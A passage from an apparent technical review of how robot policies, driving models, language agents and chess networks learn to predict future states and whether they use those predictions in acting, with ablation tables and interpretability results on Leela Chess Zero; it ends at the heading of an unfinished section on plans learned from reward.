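The video loss improved performance by 5.2 points in the original architecture and by 15.6 points with the added layers. With those layers, erasing the future information in layers 12 to 20 clearly changed the actions, so RelayWAM uses information that Fast-WAM mostly does not use.

RelayWAM did better than Zhou and colleagues' explicit design on perturbed scenes while processing only the current frame. This qualifies their claim that a model needs to represent the future separately at run time to generalise. But Wang and colleagues did not test RelayWAM on tasks seen only on video, where the latent design failed most badly.

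### Without a video generator

Every variant of Fast-WAM and Simple-WAM started as a video generator, so even the variant without the video loss had learned to predict video before training on robot data. Its lower score shows the effect of stopping video training at that point, but not how a network that had never learned to predict video would perform. The video loss may teach the model about robot scenes, or it may keep the action training from degrading what the generator had already learned.

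Choosing an action also takes more than one forward pass. Fast-WAM runs its video network once but its action network ten times, with each pass starting from the previous result. The decision is still reflexive, but the model has more opportunity to revise an action than a language model has when choosing a single token.

Two policies show that predicting the future can help without a video generator. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, added 32 future tokens to a network that denoises actions in four steps. During training, the hidden states at these tokens must match an embedding of a later camera image. (An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the image.) The extra loss is

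L_align = −cos(predicted embedding, actual embedding)

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The model never has to reproduce the image itself.

With this loss, success rose from 61.9% to 70.1% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and from 44.0% to 55.0% on 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid. The comparison policy had the same architecture, and training it for twice as long made no difference, so neither extra computation nor extra training explains the gain.

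The success rate depended on what the model had to predict. On the humanoid tasks, it was 43.9% without the loss, 49.6% when the target came from a general image model, and 55.0% when the target came from a model that Zheng and colleagues had trained to choose actions. Such a model's embedding of a later image may contain information about what the robot will do next, so part of the improvement could come from predicting the robot's own later movements as well as the scene.

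FLARE could also learn from human videos without motor commands. Zheng and colleagues chose five unfamiliar objects and gave the model ten robot demonstrations and 150 human videos of each. It succeeded 80% of the time, about twice as often as a policy trained only on data with recorded actions. FLARE's future tokens are inside the action network, which can use them to compute actions. The result therefore fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that video of a new task helps when the model can use its prediction to compute actions.

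*Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) introduced ReflexVLA, which also generates its actions without denoising. It uses image encoders and a small language model to compute the whole chunk of actions in one forward pass. Eight extra tokens, one for each action in the chunk, are trained to match embeddings of the coming camera images.

Chen and colleagues built ReflexVLA to handle moving objects. In an ablation that appears to use their conveyor-belt task, since the figures match, a prediction loss raised success from 36.8% to 62.8% and added only one millisecond. A frozen image encoder provided the prediction targets. When the encoder could change during training, success fell to 4.9%, lower than without the prediction loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an unstable target.

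On LIBERO, where objects stay still until the robot moves them, the full ReflexVLA scored 97.2% and the model it builds on scored 97.3%. Anticipation should matter less when objects stay still, but scores this close to 100% also leave little room for improvement. On the six tasks with moving objects, the average rose from 30.3% to 50.4%, though ReflexVLA also used a second camera frame and faster computation, which may account for some of the gain. Success at inserting a peg into a rotating socket fell from 18.4% to 12.4%.

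### Driving with masked future frames

A system for planning a car's path gives results similar to those of the noise experiment. In *SilentWAM*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a model that generates images and text and trained it on driving video. They replaced future frames with mask tokens and trained the model to predict what the masks covered. A perfectly trained model's hidden state at each masked position would determine the probability of every token that could belong there.

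To plan, SilentWAM receives the current frame followed by eight masked frames that cover the next four seconds. Additional tokens read all of these and give the car's future positions in the same forward pass. Zhao and colleagues tested which parts mattered, using the driving score from a benchmark called NAVSIM and the collision rate on another called nuScenes:

| Version | NAVSIM score | nuScenes collisions |
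|---|---|---|
| No training on driving video | 83.6 | 0.51% |
| Video training, no masked frames when planning | 90.9 | 0.18% |
| Video training, masked frames | 91.1 | 0.06% |
| Video training, frames generated before planning | 91.3 | 0.10% |

Most of the improvement came from training on video. The masked frames hardly changed the NAVSIM score but reduced collisions by two thirds, and generating the frames brought no consistent further benefit. Video training helped most on turns. The average distance from the recorded path fell from 1.80 to 0.40 metres on left turns, but only from 0.34 to 0.27 metres on straight roads.

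These results don't show that the masked positions still hold a prediction when the car plans. Zhao and colleagues dropped the video loss while training the planner, so the hidden states could have changed into something more useful for choosing a path. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they also didn't replace the masks with other extra tokens, so some of the benefit could come from additional computation. The collision tests are limited because other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the planned one.

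### One future or several

Simple-WAM computes its prediction before it generates any actions, then uses the same hidden states throughout action generation. Those states may describe how a scene usually develops when someone follows the instruction, but they cannot change with the candidate action. The model therefore cannot use them to predict that reaching from the left would knock over a bottle while reaching from above would not.

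FLARE's future tokens can attend to the partly denoised actions, so its prediction can depend on what the robot is about to do. Zheng and colleagues observed that the policy often moved around a nearby bottle, while the comparison policy often knocked it over. A robot that anticipated the collision would do this, but so would one that had learned a better habit without anticipating it. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether changing the predicted outcome would change the robot's path.

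*The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026) describes a driving model in which a predicted future and a tentative action influence each other. The driving score fell from 87.9 to 81.6 when the prediction could not influence the action, and to 84.9 when the action could not influence the prediction. Computing the future over several steps helped, unlike in SilentWAM. The model revises one plan based on its predicted result, which is closer to evaluating an action than predicting a single future in advance would be.

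A policy can also predict the consequences of its actions without considering alternatives. In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one network to choose an action that leads towards a goal and another to predict the hidden state that would follow. At run time, the two networks take turns for five steps to produce a single sequence of actions, with each new action based on the predicted result of the last one. The method succeeded in 86.8% of trials on four simulated control tasks and planned 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than a method that searches through many sequences.

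Some robot systems explicitly compare candidate actions. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the τ₀ world model, which can either predict video and actions together or simulate several candidate action chunks.

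## Language agents trained to predict what their actions do

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing commands, such as "go to desk 1", and reads the results as text. Predicting a command's result is therefore ordinary next-token prediction, which the model can learn with the same weights it uses to act. Agents that learn this usually complete more tasks, but an audit from September 2026 found that most of the improvement can remain when agents learn to predict the wrong results.

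### Trying what the expert didn't do

An agent that learns by imitation sees only the expert's actions, so it never finds out what the alternatives would have done. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the agent try some of them. At each state sᵢ in the expert's recordings, the agent carries out K other actions and records the state that follows each one. It then learns to predict these states, with the loss

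L_pred = −Σ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ)

where aᵢʲ is the jth alternative action and sᵢʲ is the state it led to. The data also include the expert's own actions and their results. After one pass through these examples, the same weights learn to imitate the expert's action aᵢ:

L_imit = −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues call the first step implicit world modeling. The agent doesn't generate any predicted states when it later performs a task.

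One environment is ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one example, the agent has to put two books on a bed and has just reached a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. The agent learns that examining the desk instead would return "Nothing happens." The ALFWorld data contains 189,279 examples, covering the expert's action and eight randomly chosen alternatives at each of 21,031 expert states. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent predicts a summary of the next page. It can learn that "Buy Now" leads straight to a confirmation page even if it hasn't chosen a colour.

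Zhang and colleagues also tested a second use of the same alternatives, called self-reflection. The model sees what each action led to and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, for example because a $30 shirt exceeds a $20 budget. It then learns to write such an explanation followed by the action. The table gives success rates for both methods, and for imitation alone with the same number of training updates:

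| Environment | Model | Imitation | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama 3B | 78.1% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | 78.1% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| ALFWorld | Llama 8B | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop | Llama 3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | 51.6% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| WebShop | Llama 8B | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner | Llama 3B | 19.4% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
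| TravelPlanner | Qwen 7B | 16.7% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| TravelPlanner | Llama 8B | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |

Training agents to predict what their actions do raised success by 4.7 to 5.5 points on ALFWorld and by 4.6 to 18.4 points on WebShop. On TravelPlanner, where the agent plans a trip of several days under a list of constraints, self-reflection did better than prediction with all three models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction helps most when the environment responds consistently, and that self-reflection helps most when failures come from faulty reasoning.

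The agents also did better on unfamiliar tasks. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, training on prediction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, and the other two models' rates by 3.1 and 6.2 points. Success on a tool-use benchmark with missing tools, missing information or long distracting inputs rose by 0.9 to 5.3 points but stayed below 13%. The ALFWorld tests change the tasks and rooms but not what actions do, so an agent could pass them using stored predictions, without working out consequences afresh.

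The agents that learned to predict improved steadily as they tried more alternatives at each state. Learning the outcomes of those alternatives also seems to help more than learning only that the expert chose differently. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, it reached 82.8% on ALFWorld and 53.1% on WebShop, both lower than with prediction. This comparison is imperfect because the preference training was unstable, and they had to report the best model from before training collapsed.

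Zhang and colleagues kept any written reasoning in the expert data, so their experiments don't purely test decisions made without it. The ALFWorld and WebShop demonstrations apparently contained none, so the results there come closer. Making the imitation-trained 8-billion-parameter model reason at length before acting lowered its success rate from 80.5% to 25.8% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to zero on WebShop.

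### Rewards for wrong predictions

An agent that learns to predict the results of its actions may improve because it understands its environment better, or because the extra training changes its behaviour in some other way. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tried to tell these explanations apart.

In one reinforcement learning method, a model reads the history, the current observation and an action, then writes some reasoning and a prediction of the next observation. The prediction gets a reward of 1 if its embedding is similar enough to that of a target observation, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each prediction, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The model gets no expert demonstrations and no reward for completing tasks.

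Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. In the first, they used the true next observations as targets. In the second, they shuffled the targets across the training data, so the target for opening a fridge might be what the agent saw after walking to a desk. In the third, they gave each prediction a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip, regardless of its content.

They then had each agent attempt every ALFWorld task 64 times, writing out its reasoning before each action. In the main test, the prompt listed the actions the game would currently accept. In a harder test, the agent had to write its own commands without this list.

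| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Success per attempt without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 8.95% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.52% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.34% |

With the list, training on true observations raised success per attempt by 25.8 points. Mismatched observations produced 89% of that gain and coin flips produced 73%, even though training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting. True observations gave the highest success on a single attempt, but their advantage over mismatched ones disappeared by eight attempts. A second training method, in which the model learns from a teacher that sees the target observation, gave a similar result, with 29.3% success for true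 observations and 26.7% for mismatched ones.

Much of the improvement probably came from more basic skills, which an agent can evidently learn without learning what its actions do. The untrained agent failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps, for example because its command was badly formed or impossible in the current situation. All three kinds of training reduced this to less than 20%. They also reduced repeated actions from 25% of steps to between 2% and 3%.

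The coin flips don't explain everything, since it also helped to reward some predictions more than others for their content. When Che and colleagues randomly shuffled the eight rewards for each input among its eight predictions, success fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. In the mismatched case, prediction accuracy rose from 27.3% to 49.6% even though task success fell.

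### Better predictions, same immediate choices

Without the list, the ALFWorld agent trained on true observations did worst of the three. It failed to carry out an action on 65% of steps, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched observations. The reason is unclear, especially as one might expect knowledge of the environment to matter more when an agent has to compose its own commands.

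Che and colleagues found only part of this reversal in ScienceWorld, a text environment for school-level science experiments, where they also gave no list. The agent trained on true observations solved the fewest different tasks, but it succeeded on the largest share of attempts, 1.7% compared with 1.1% and 1.3% for the other two. These success rates are too low to show much about how useful the predictions were.

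The test closest to a reflexive decision used 710 situations from ALFWorld. Che and colleagues first measured the gap between the log probabilities each model assigned to the true next observation and to a mismatched one. The gap was 9.19 nats larger for the model trained on true observations than for the model trained on mismatched ones, which corresponds to a factor of about 9,800 in relative probability.

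They then measured the probability that each model gave to each allowed action when it had to answer without reasoning. These probabilities were similar across all the models, so training had greatly changed what the models predicted but had hardly affected their immediate choices. Similarly, Fast-WAM's actions barely depended on the future that a probe could read from its hidden states.

After writing out their reasoning, the trained models differed more clearly from the untrained one, and their choices became more like one another's. They also considered alternatives more often. In one case, the agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that the microwave would not heat an apple, considered using the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and succeeded. Agents changed their minds on 9% to 12% of steps, up from 6%, though an independent check confirmed only 40 of 60 steps labeled as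 changes of mind.

The direct scoring is also limited because it made the models answer immediately, whereas all their training had included written reasoning. An agent trained to act immediately might learn to use its predictions.

### Why the audit doesn't settle the matter

The audit shows that an improvement over an untrained model is poor evidence that an agent has learned to anticipate results. It is less informative about the gains Zhang and colleagues found. Their agents learned the text of each result directly, without a similarity reward, and then imitated an expert. The imitation stage, which the audited method lacks, may teach an agent to use its predictions when it acts. In the robot experiments, too, a prediction of a new task helped only when the action network had learned to use predictions.

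The starting points also differ. Agents that only imitated the expert already succeeded on 78% to 80% of ALFWorld tasks, so they must have known how to write valid commands. Better-formed commands can explain a rise from 11.5% to 30%, but probably not one from 80% to 86%. Che and colleagues also used a single 7-billion-parameter model for all their text experiments. Testing whether the earlier gains depend on correct predictions would require repeating the training that produced them with mismatched results, while keeping the imitation stage.

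Che and colleagues also cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes that supports the opposite conclusion. Training a model to predict the true state of the cube made that state easier to read with a probe, and models whose states could be probed more accurately improved more in later reinforcement learning.

### Learning to act and predict together

Reinforcement learning produces the data for prediction anyway, since the agent sees what happens after every action it takes. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use these results as additional training targets. Their method, PaW, minimises

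L = L_RL + λL_pred

where L_RL rewards successful actions and L_pred is the error in predicting the next observation. Both parts train the same weights. The observation comes after the action in the text, so the model can't use it to choose the action. The agent makes no predictions when it performs a task, like the robot policies that drop video prediction at run time.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PaW raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. Lu and colleagues ran a control much like the one in the audit, pairing actions with the wrong results, and another that replaced the results with random tokens:

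| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true results | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With results of other actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With true results, ordinary prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Mismatched results produced only 28% of the gain on ALFWorld and 8% on WebShop, nearly the opposite of the audit's finding. The agent in this comparison already learns from success at the task, which teaches it to write valid commands even without prediction. Correct predictions may therefore matter mainly once an agent has these basic skills, but this explanation is a guess because the two studies also used different models and losses.

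The last row of the table shows that predicting true results can do harm. An observation may contain product names or codes that nobody could predict. If the model gives a token probability p, the ordinary loss pushes on it with strength 1 − p, so a random code with a probability of 0.001 gets almost the strongest possible push. Lu and colleagues use a loss whose push is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for the same token. They also ignore tokens whose probability is already above 0.2. The model then learns most from tokens it can partly predict.

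PaW further adjusts how much prediction counts. For each group of attempts at the same task,

λ = 1 − (average reward) / (maximum reward)

so if the agent succeeds on three of four attempts, λ is 0.25. Keeping λ at 1 lowered success by 2.4 points on ALFWorld and 1.6 on WebShop. The method also predicts results only for the 75% of actions about which the agent was least certain.

The gains were smaller for more capable agents. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 3.0 points on ALFWorld, but by only 1.0 point with a stronger reinforcement learning algorithm. A Llama model that hardly ever succeeded at WebShop, and so had almost no rewards to learn from, gained the most, with its success rate rising from 4.0% to 62.2%. Predicting what its actions would do let this agent learn from failed attempts until it began to succeed.

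### Predicting what the agent needs to know

An observation may leave out what matters for the next decision, even if the agent can predict it perfectly. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, build the training target from the agent's own beliefs and questions. In each state, the agent writes three things it believes about how the environment works and three things it doesn't know but that could affect its next action. A search then finds recorded actions and results that bear on these statements. A larger language model uses this evidence to write a short text that corrects the agent's beliefs and answers its questions. The agent learns to produce this text from the current state.

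Cai and colleagues compared this with implicit world modeling. Both kinds of agent next imitated 32 expert demonstrations and then went through reinforcement learning. The success rates are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Prediction target | ALFWorld, after imitation | ALFWorld, after reinforcement learning | WebShop, after imitation | WebShop, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
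| None | 12.0% | 74.0% | 4.2% | 59.4% |
| Next observation | 3.1% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 67.2% |
| Answers to the agent's questions | 24.7% | 83.1% | 10.7% | 73.4% |

Training the agent to predict the next observation made it worse after imitation, unlike in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is the small number of demonstrations. A model that has just learned to write observations may need more than 32 demonstrations to switch back to writing actions.

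That can't be the whole explanation, because next-observation prediction also had mixed results when Cai and colleagues trained agents on a larger mixture of demonstrations from four environments. It raised success on science tasks from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%. The weighted average fell slightly, from 61.1% to 59.6%. Training on answers to the agent's questions raised the average to 69.3% and improved results in all four environments.

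The questions and the search for evidence both contributed. After imitation on ALFWorld, the full method succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% without the agent's statements and 19.3% without the search. Success was 20.8% when the larger model instead wrote a lesson in hindsight from the same evidence. Predicting a short description of what had changed gave only 9.4% in a single run, so removing irrelevant details from the observation is not enough.

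These targets describe how the environment works but don't predict the result of a particular action. The resulting agents also write more before they act, averaging 99 tokens per response on ALFWorld, compared with 58 after next-observation training. Most of the extra tokens are reasoning, so the method may improve explicit reasoning without improving reflexive decisions.

### Judging predicted results by their value

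A long observation may have little bearing on the task, while a short one may be decisive. Opening a cabinet can reveal many irrelevant objects, whereas heating a mug produces only a brief confirmation but may be exactly what the task requires. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, therefore combine a world model with a critic, a network that estimates the probability of eventual success from a given state. The value of a possible action a is

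q(a) = V(predicted state after a)

where V is the critic's estimate. During training, the agent proposes four actions in each state and carries out the first. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct proposal, and the critic evaluates the resulting states. Training then makes the action with the highest q more likely and the others less likely.

Gao and colleagues first checked whether such comparisons help a fixed agent choose actions. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 56.9% of the time when it took the most common of its four proposals, 66.4% when it took the one with the best predicted result, and 70.4% when it chose using the true result of each proposal. The critic was unreliable when its estimates were close together. In one test, it ranked 57% of all action pairs correctly, but it got 11 of 12 right when one action had always led to success and the other never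 had.

They then trained the agent on these preferences alone, without any reward from the task. Its success rate without the other networks rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on the most common proposal instead, with the same data and number of updates, resulted in 56.9%. This is good evidence that information about consequences can improve a policy even when it acts without the predictions.

The full method also uses the predicted values to train the critic and gives more weight to the kinds of preferences that earlier trials confirmed. With a similar number of real actions in training, it reached 87.5% on ALFWorld and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO.

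Gao and colleagues tested what each part contributed, using a simpler version without the additional critic training, which scored 88.4% and 47.2%. Without the preferences, success fell to 78.5% and 40.8%. Freezing the world model early gave 76.3% and 38.7% in a single run, because its predictions became less accurate as the agent reached new situations. But a version that learned the value of each action directly, without predicting any observations, reached 84.4% and 46.1%. These scores are only 4.0 and 1.1 points below the simpler version's, and individual runs varied by more than that, so much of the benefit may come from comparing actions, however the agent estimates their value.

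In the same experiments, a single run of PaW reached 85.4% on ALFWorld but only 35.6% on ScienceWorld, slightly below PPO's score there. Learning to predict observations may help in a simple environment but fail in one where success depends on a long series of preparatory steps.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, instead train an agent to write out a forecast and its chance of success before it acts, which makes the planning explicit. Gao and colleagues' agent does not write such a forecast, although its responses can be up to 256 tokens long and may include some reasoning.

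In this method, networks separate from the policy compare alternative actions by their predicted consequences during training. The policy only has to learn which action they selected. After training, it more often completes the necessary steps before putting an object in place, such as washing a plate before storing it. A learned habit could explain this, as it could for the robot that moved around the bottle.

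## Game-playing networks that move without search

A chess engine usually searches thousands of continuations before each move. Researchers have trained networks on the results of such searches and then had them play without searching, much as Gao and colleagues trained an agent on choices computed by other networks. The chess networks play very well, and in difficult positions one of them represents moves several turns ahead. Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban also form plans, although they learned from reward alone, without a planner's moves to copy.

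### Strong chess from one evaluation per move

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games people had played on Lichess. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the player's chance of winning with each legal move in each position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

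They then trained transformers to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It receives a position and one possible move, but no later positions, and gives a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest average predicted chance of winning.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a series of correct moves. AlphaZero, a chess system, solved 95.6% using search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in the network's training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

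The network was weaker against other programs. Its rating was 2299 in a tournament where Stockfish, using the same search that produced the training data, had a rating of 2711. With that gap, Stockfish would win about 90% of the points in a match between them.

### What an evaluation leaves out

An engine's evaluation compresses predictions about many continuations into one number. Let V(s) be the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is. Ignoring draws, a complete search would give

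V(s) = max over moves a of [1 − V(position after a)]

where the subtraction reflects that the opponent moves next. Stockfish can't search to the end of most games, so it stops earlier and estimates the value of the positions it has reached.

Suppose White can either take a pawn or castle. After the capture, most of Black's replies leave White with an 80% chance of winning, but one leaves only 10%. A strong opponent will find that reply, so the capture is worth 10%. If castling is worth 55%, White should castle. A network trained on these values is given 10% and 55%, but not the reply that makes the capture bad. To predict 10% in a new position, the network could work out the reply or rely on a pattern that often accompanies such replies, such as an exposed king.

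Compression also discards information about how to win. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked the same as a mate in five. In winning positions their network sometimes switched from one plan to another and occasionally drew or lost as a result. They therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had a winning chance above 99%, so the Lichess ratings include a little search in positions that the network had practically won.

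The network also receives no record of earlier positions, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, a repetition that allows a draw. The program checks whether the next move would cause such a repetition, but the network can't plan to avoid being forced into one later.

Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to other programs came from a single tactical mistake. In one game, the network preferred a capture that Stockfish rated as bad, but one move later its evaluation matched Stockfish's. Looking slightly further ahead with the same evaluations might have exposed the mistake.

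A smaller, 9-million-parameter version of the network also played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539, so its strength depended partly on familiar kinds of position. Knowledge of how the pieces move seems to generalise better. In *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a 270-million-parameter network trained by imitation consistently chose legal moves in positions unlike its training data.

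### Predicting values or copying moves

Ruoss and colleagues compared three versions of their smaller network. One learned to predict the value of each move, one the value of each position, and one only Stockfish's best move. To play using position values, a program makes each legal move on a copy of the board, and the network evaluates the resulting position. The table gives ratings relative to the version trained to imitate Stockfish's move choices.

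| Training target | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so a given set of games provides about 30 times as many move values as best moves. When trained on equal numbers of examples, networks that predicted move values and networks that predicted position values did equally well, but networks that imitated the best move were still far behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone provides too little information, since it doesn't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses at once. They expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would largely close the gap.

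The networks trained on values also run about 30 times per decision, whereas the imitating network runs once, so some of their advantage could come from the additional computation. A program outside the network then compares the moves by picking the largest number. Strong play by this method therefore doesn't show that a network can compare alternatives within a single forward pass.

### Future moves inside Leela

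Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines search with a network. Part of that network, the policy network, gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. Without search, the policy network scored 2292 in the tournament described above, about the same as the network that evaluates every move separately.

Leela's policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A move's final score depends only on the hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network might also represent later moves at the squares those moves involve.

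In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since recognizing simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also removed puzzles that Leela itself failed, which left 22,500. These positions were especially likely to reveal look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

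For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched hidden states from the changed position into a run on the original one, one square and layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

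As a control, they took the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching it lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. Still, a square can matter for reasons unrelated to a later move, such as being unguarded and next to the king.

An experiment by Jenner and colleagues addresses this objection. They found attention heads that follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move would put a knight on a certain square, for example, they stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of that square. This should hide from the network what a knight could do from there, even though no knight has arrived yet. In 60% of the puzzles tested, blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5.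 Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

Another head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the attention weight linking those two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network thus uses information about a later move when it chooses the current one.

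Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square, given Leela's hidden states and the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. They used only puzzles that Leela solved and that had one best line, which makes such high accuracy possible.

These effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. In 83% of the selected puzzles, both moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece.

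### Longer lines and a second option

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both players' turns. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network. Patching showed that the fifth move's landing square also affected the first move in most types of puzzle.

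The effect depended heavily on the pattern of moves. It was strongest when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere. L12H12 responded to this pattern whether it began at the first move or the third. L12H12 also mattered most in positions leading to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate. Leela may have learned several mechanisms for common tactical patterns instead of one general method of looking ahead. Cruz could not determine whether the results reflect true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

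Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where Leela gave the first move of each about equal probability. Patching the landing square of line B's third move often made line A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This resembles the test for comparison proposed earlier, in which worsening one route's outcome should shift the choice to the other.

However, the network's probabilities must add up to one:

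P(A) = e^(score of A) / [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) + …]

Anything that lowers B's score therefore raises A's probability, even if the network scored each line independently. L12H12 seemed to work this way, carrying information back within each line but not between lines. Scoring two lines by where they lead and then favouring the higher score would still be a simple comparison by consequences, like the one that successor features allow. But the patching doesn't show that the scores contain predicted outcomes, because it may only have removed a tactical pattern that supported one of the moves.

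### When later layers override the right move

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by using the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose at each layer. This method leaves out what all later layers add to the hidden states, then uses the normal output stage to turn the result into move probabilities.

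The choices generally improved with depth, from a rating of 1082 at layer 10 to 2268 for the whole network. Yet in some puzzles an intermediate layer favoured the correct move and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using criteria otherwise similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept only those in which Leela, given the first move, would play the rest of the solution correctly.

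An intermediate layer might have favored the correct move by chance, so the researchers repeated the tests for look-ahead. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one example, removing the single L12H12 connection lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore supported the correct move, but something else outweighed it.

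The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captured nor gave check. To see why, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer's preferred moves would change features of the position, such as the safety of the player's king:

preference = Σ (probability of move) × (feature after move − feature before)

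Later layers increasingly favoured safe positions over attacking ones. In most games caution is probably sensible, but these puzzles reward a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered the hidden states at layer 13 to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures. Steering in random directions helped much less.

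This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. It's less clear that steering only uncovered answers Leela had already found, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so a general push towards aggression can help even where look-ahead has found nothing.

Leela's policy network learns to match how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective did not favour the wrong moves. Such positions had probably never occurred in training, so the network may have applied a preference that worked well elsewhere. Its failure to play the right move is therefore poor evidence that it did not look ahead.

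### Plans learned from reward

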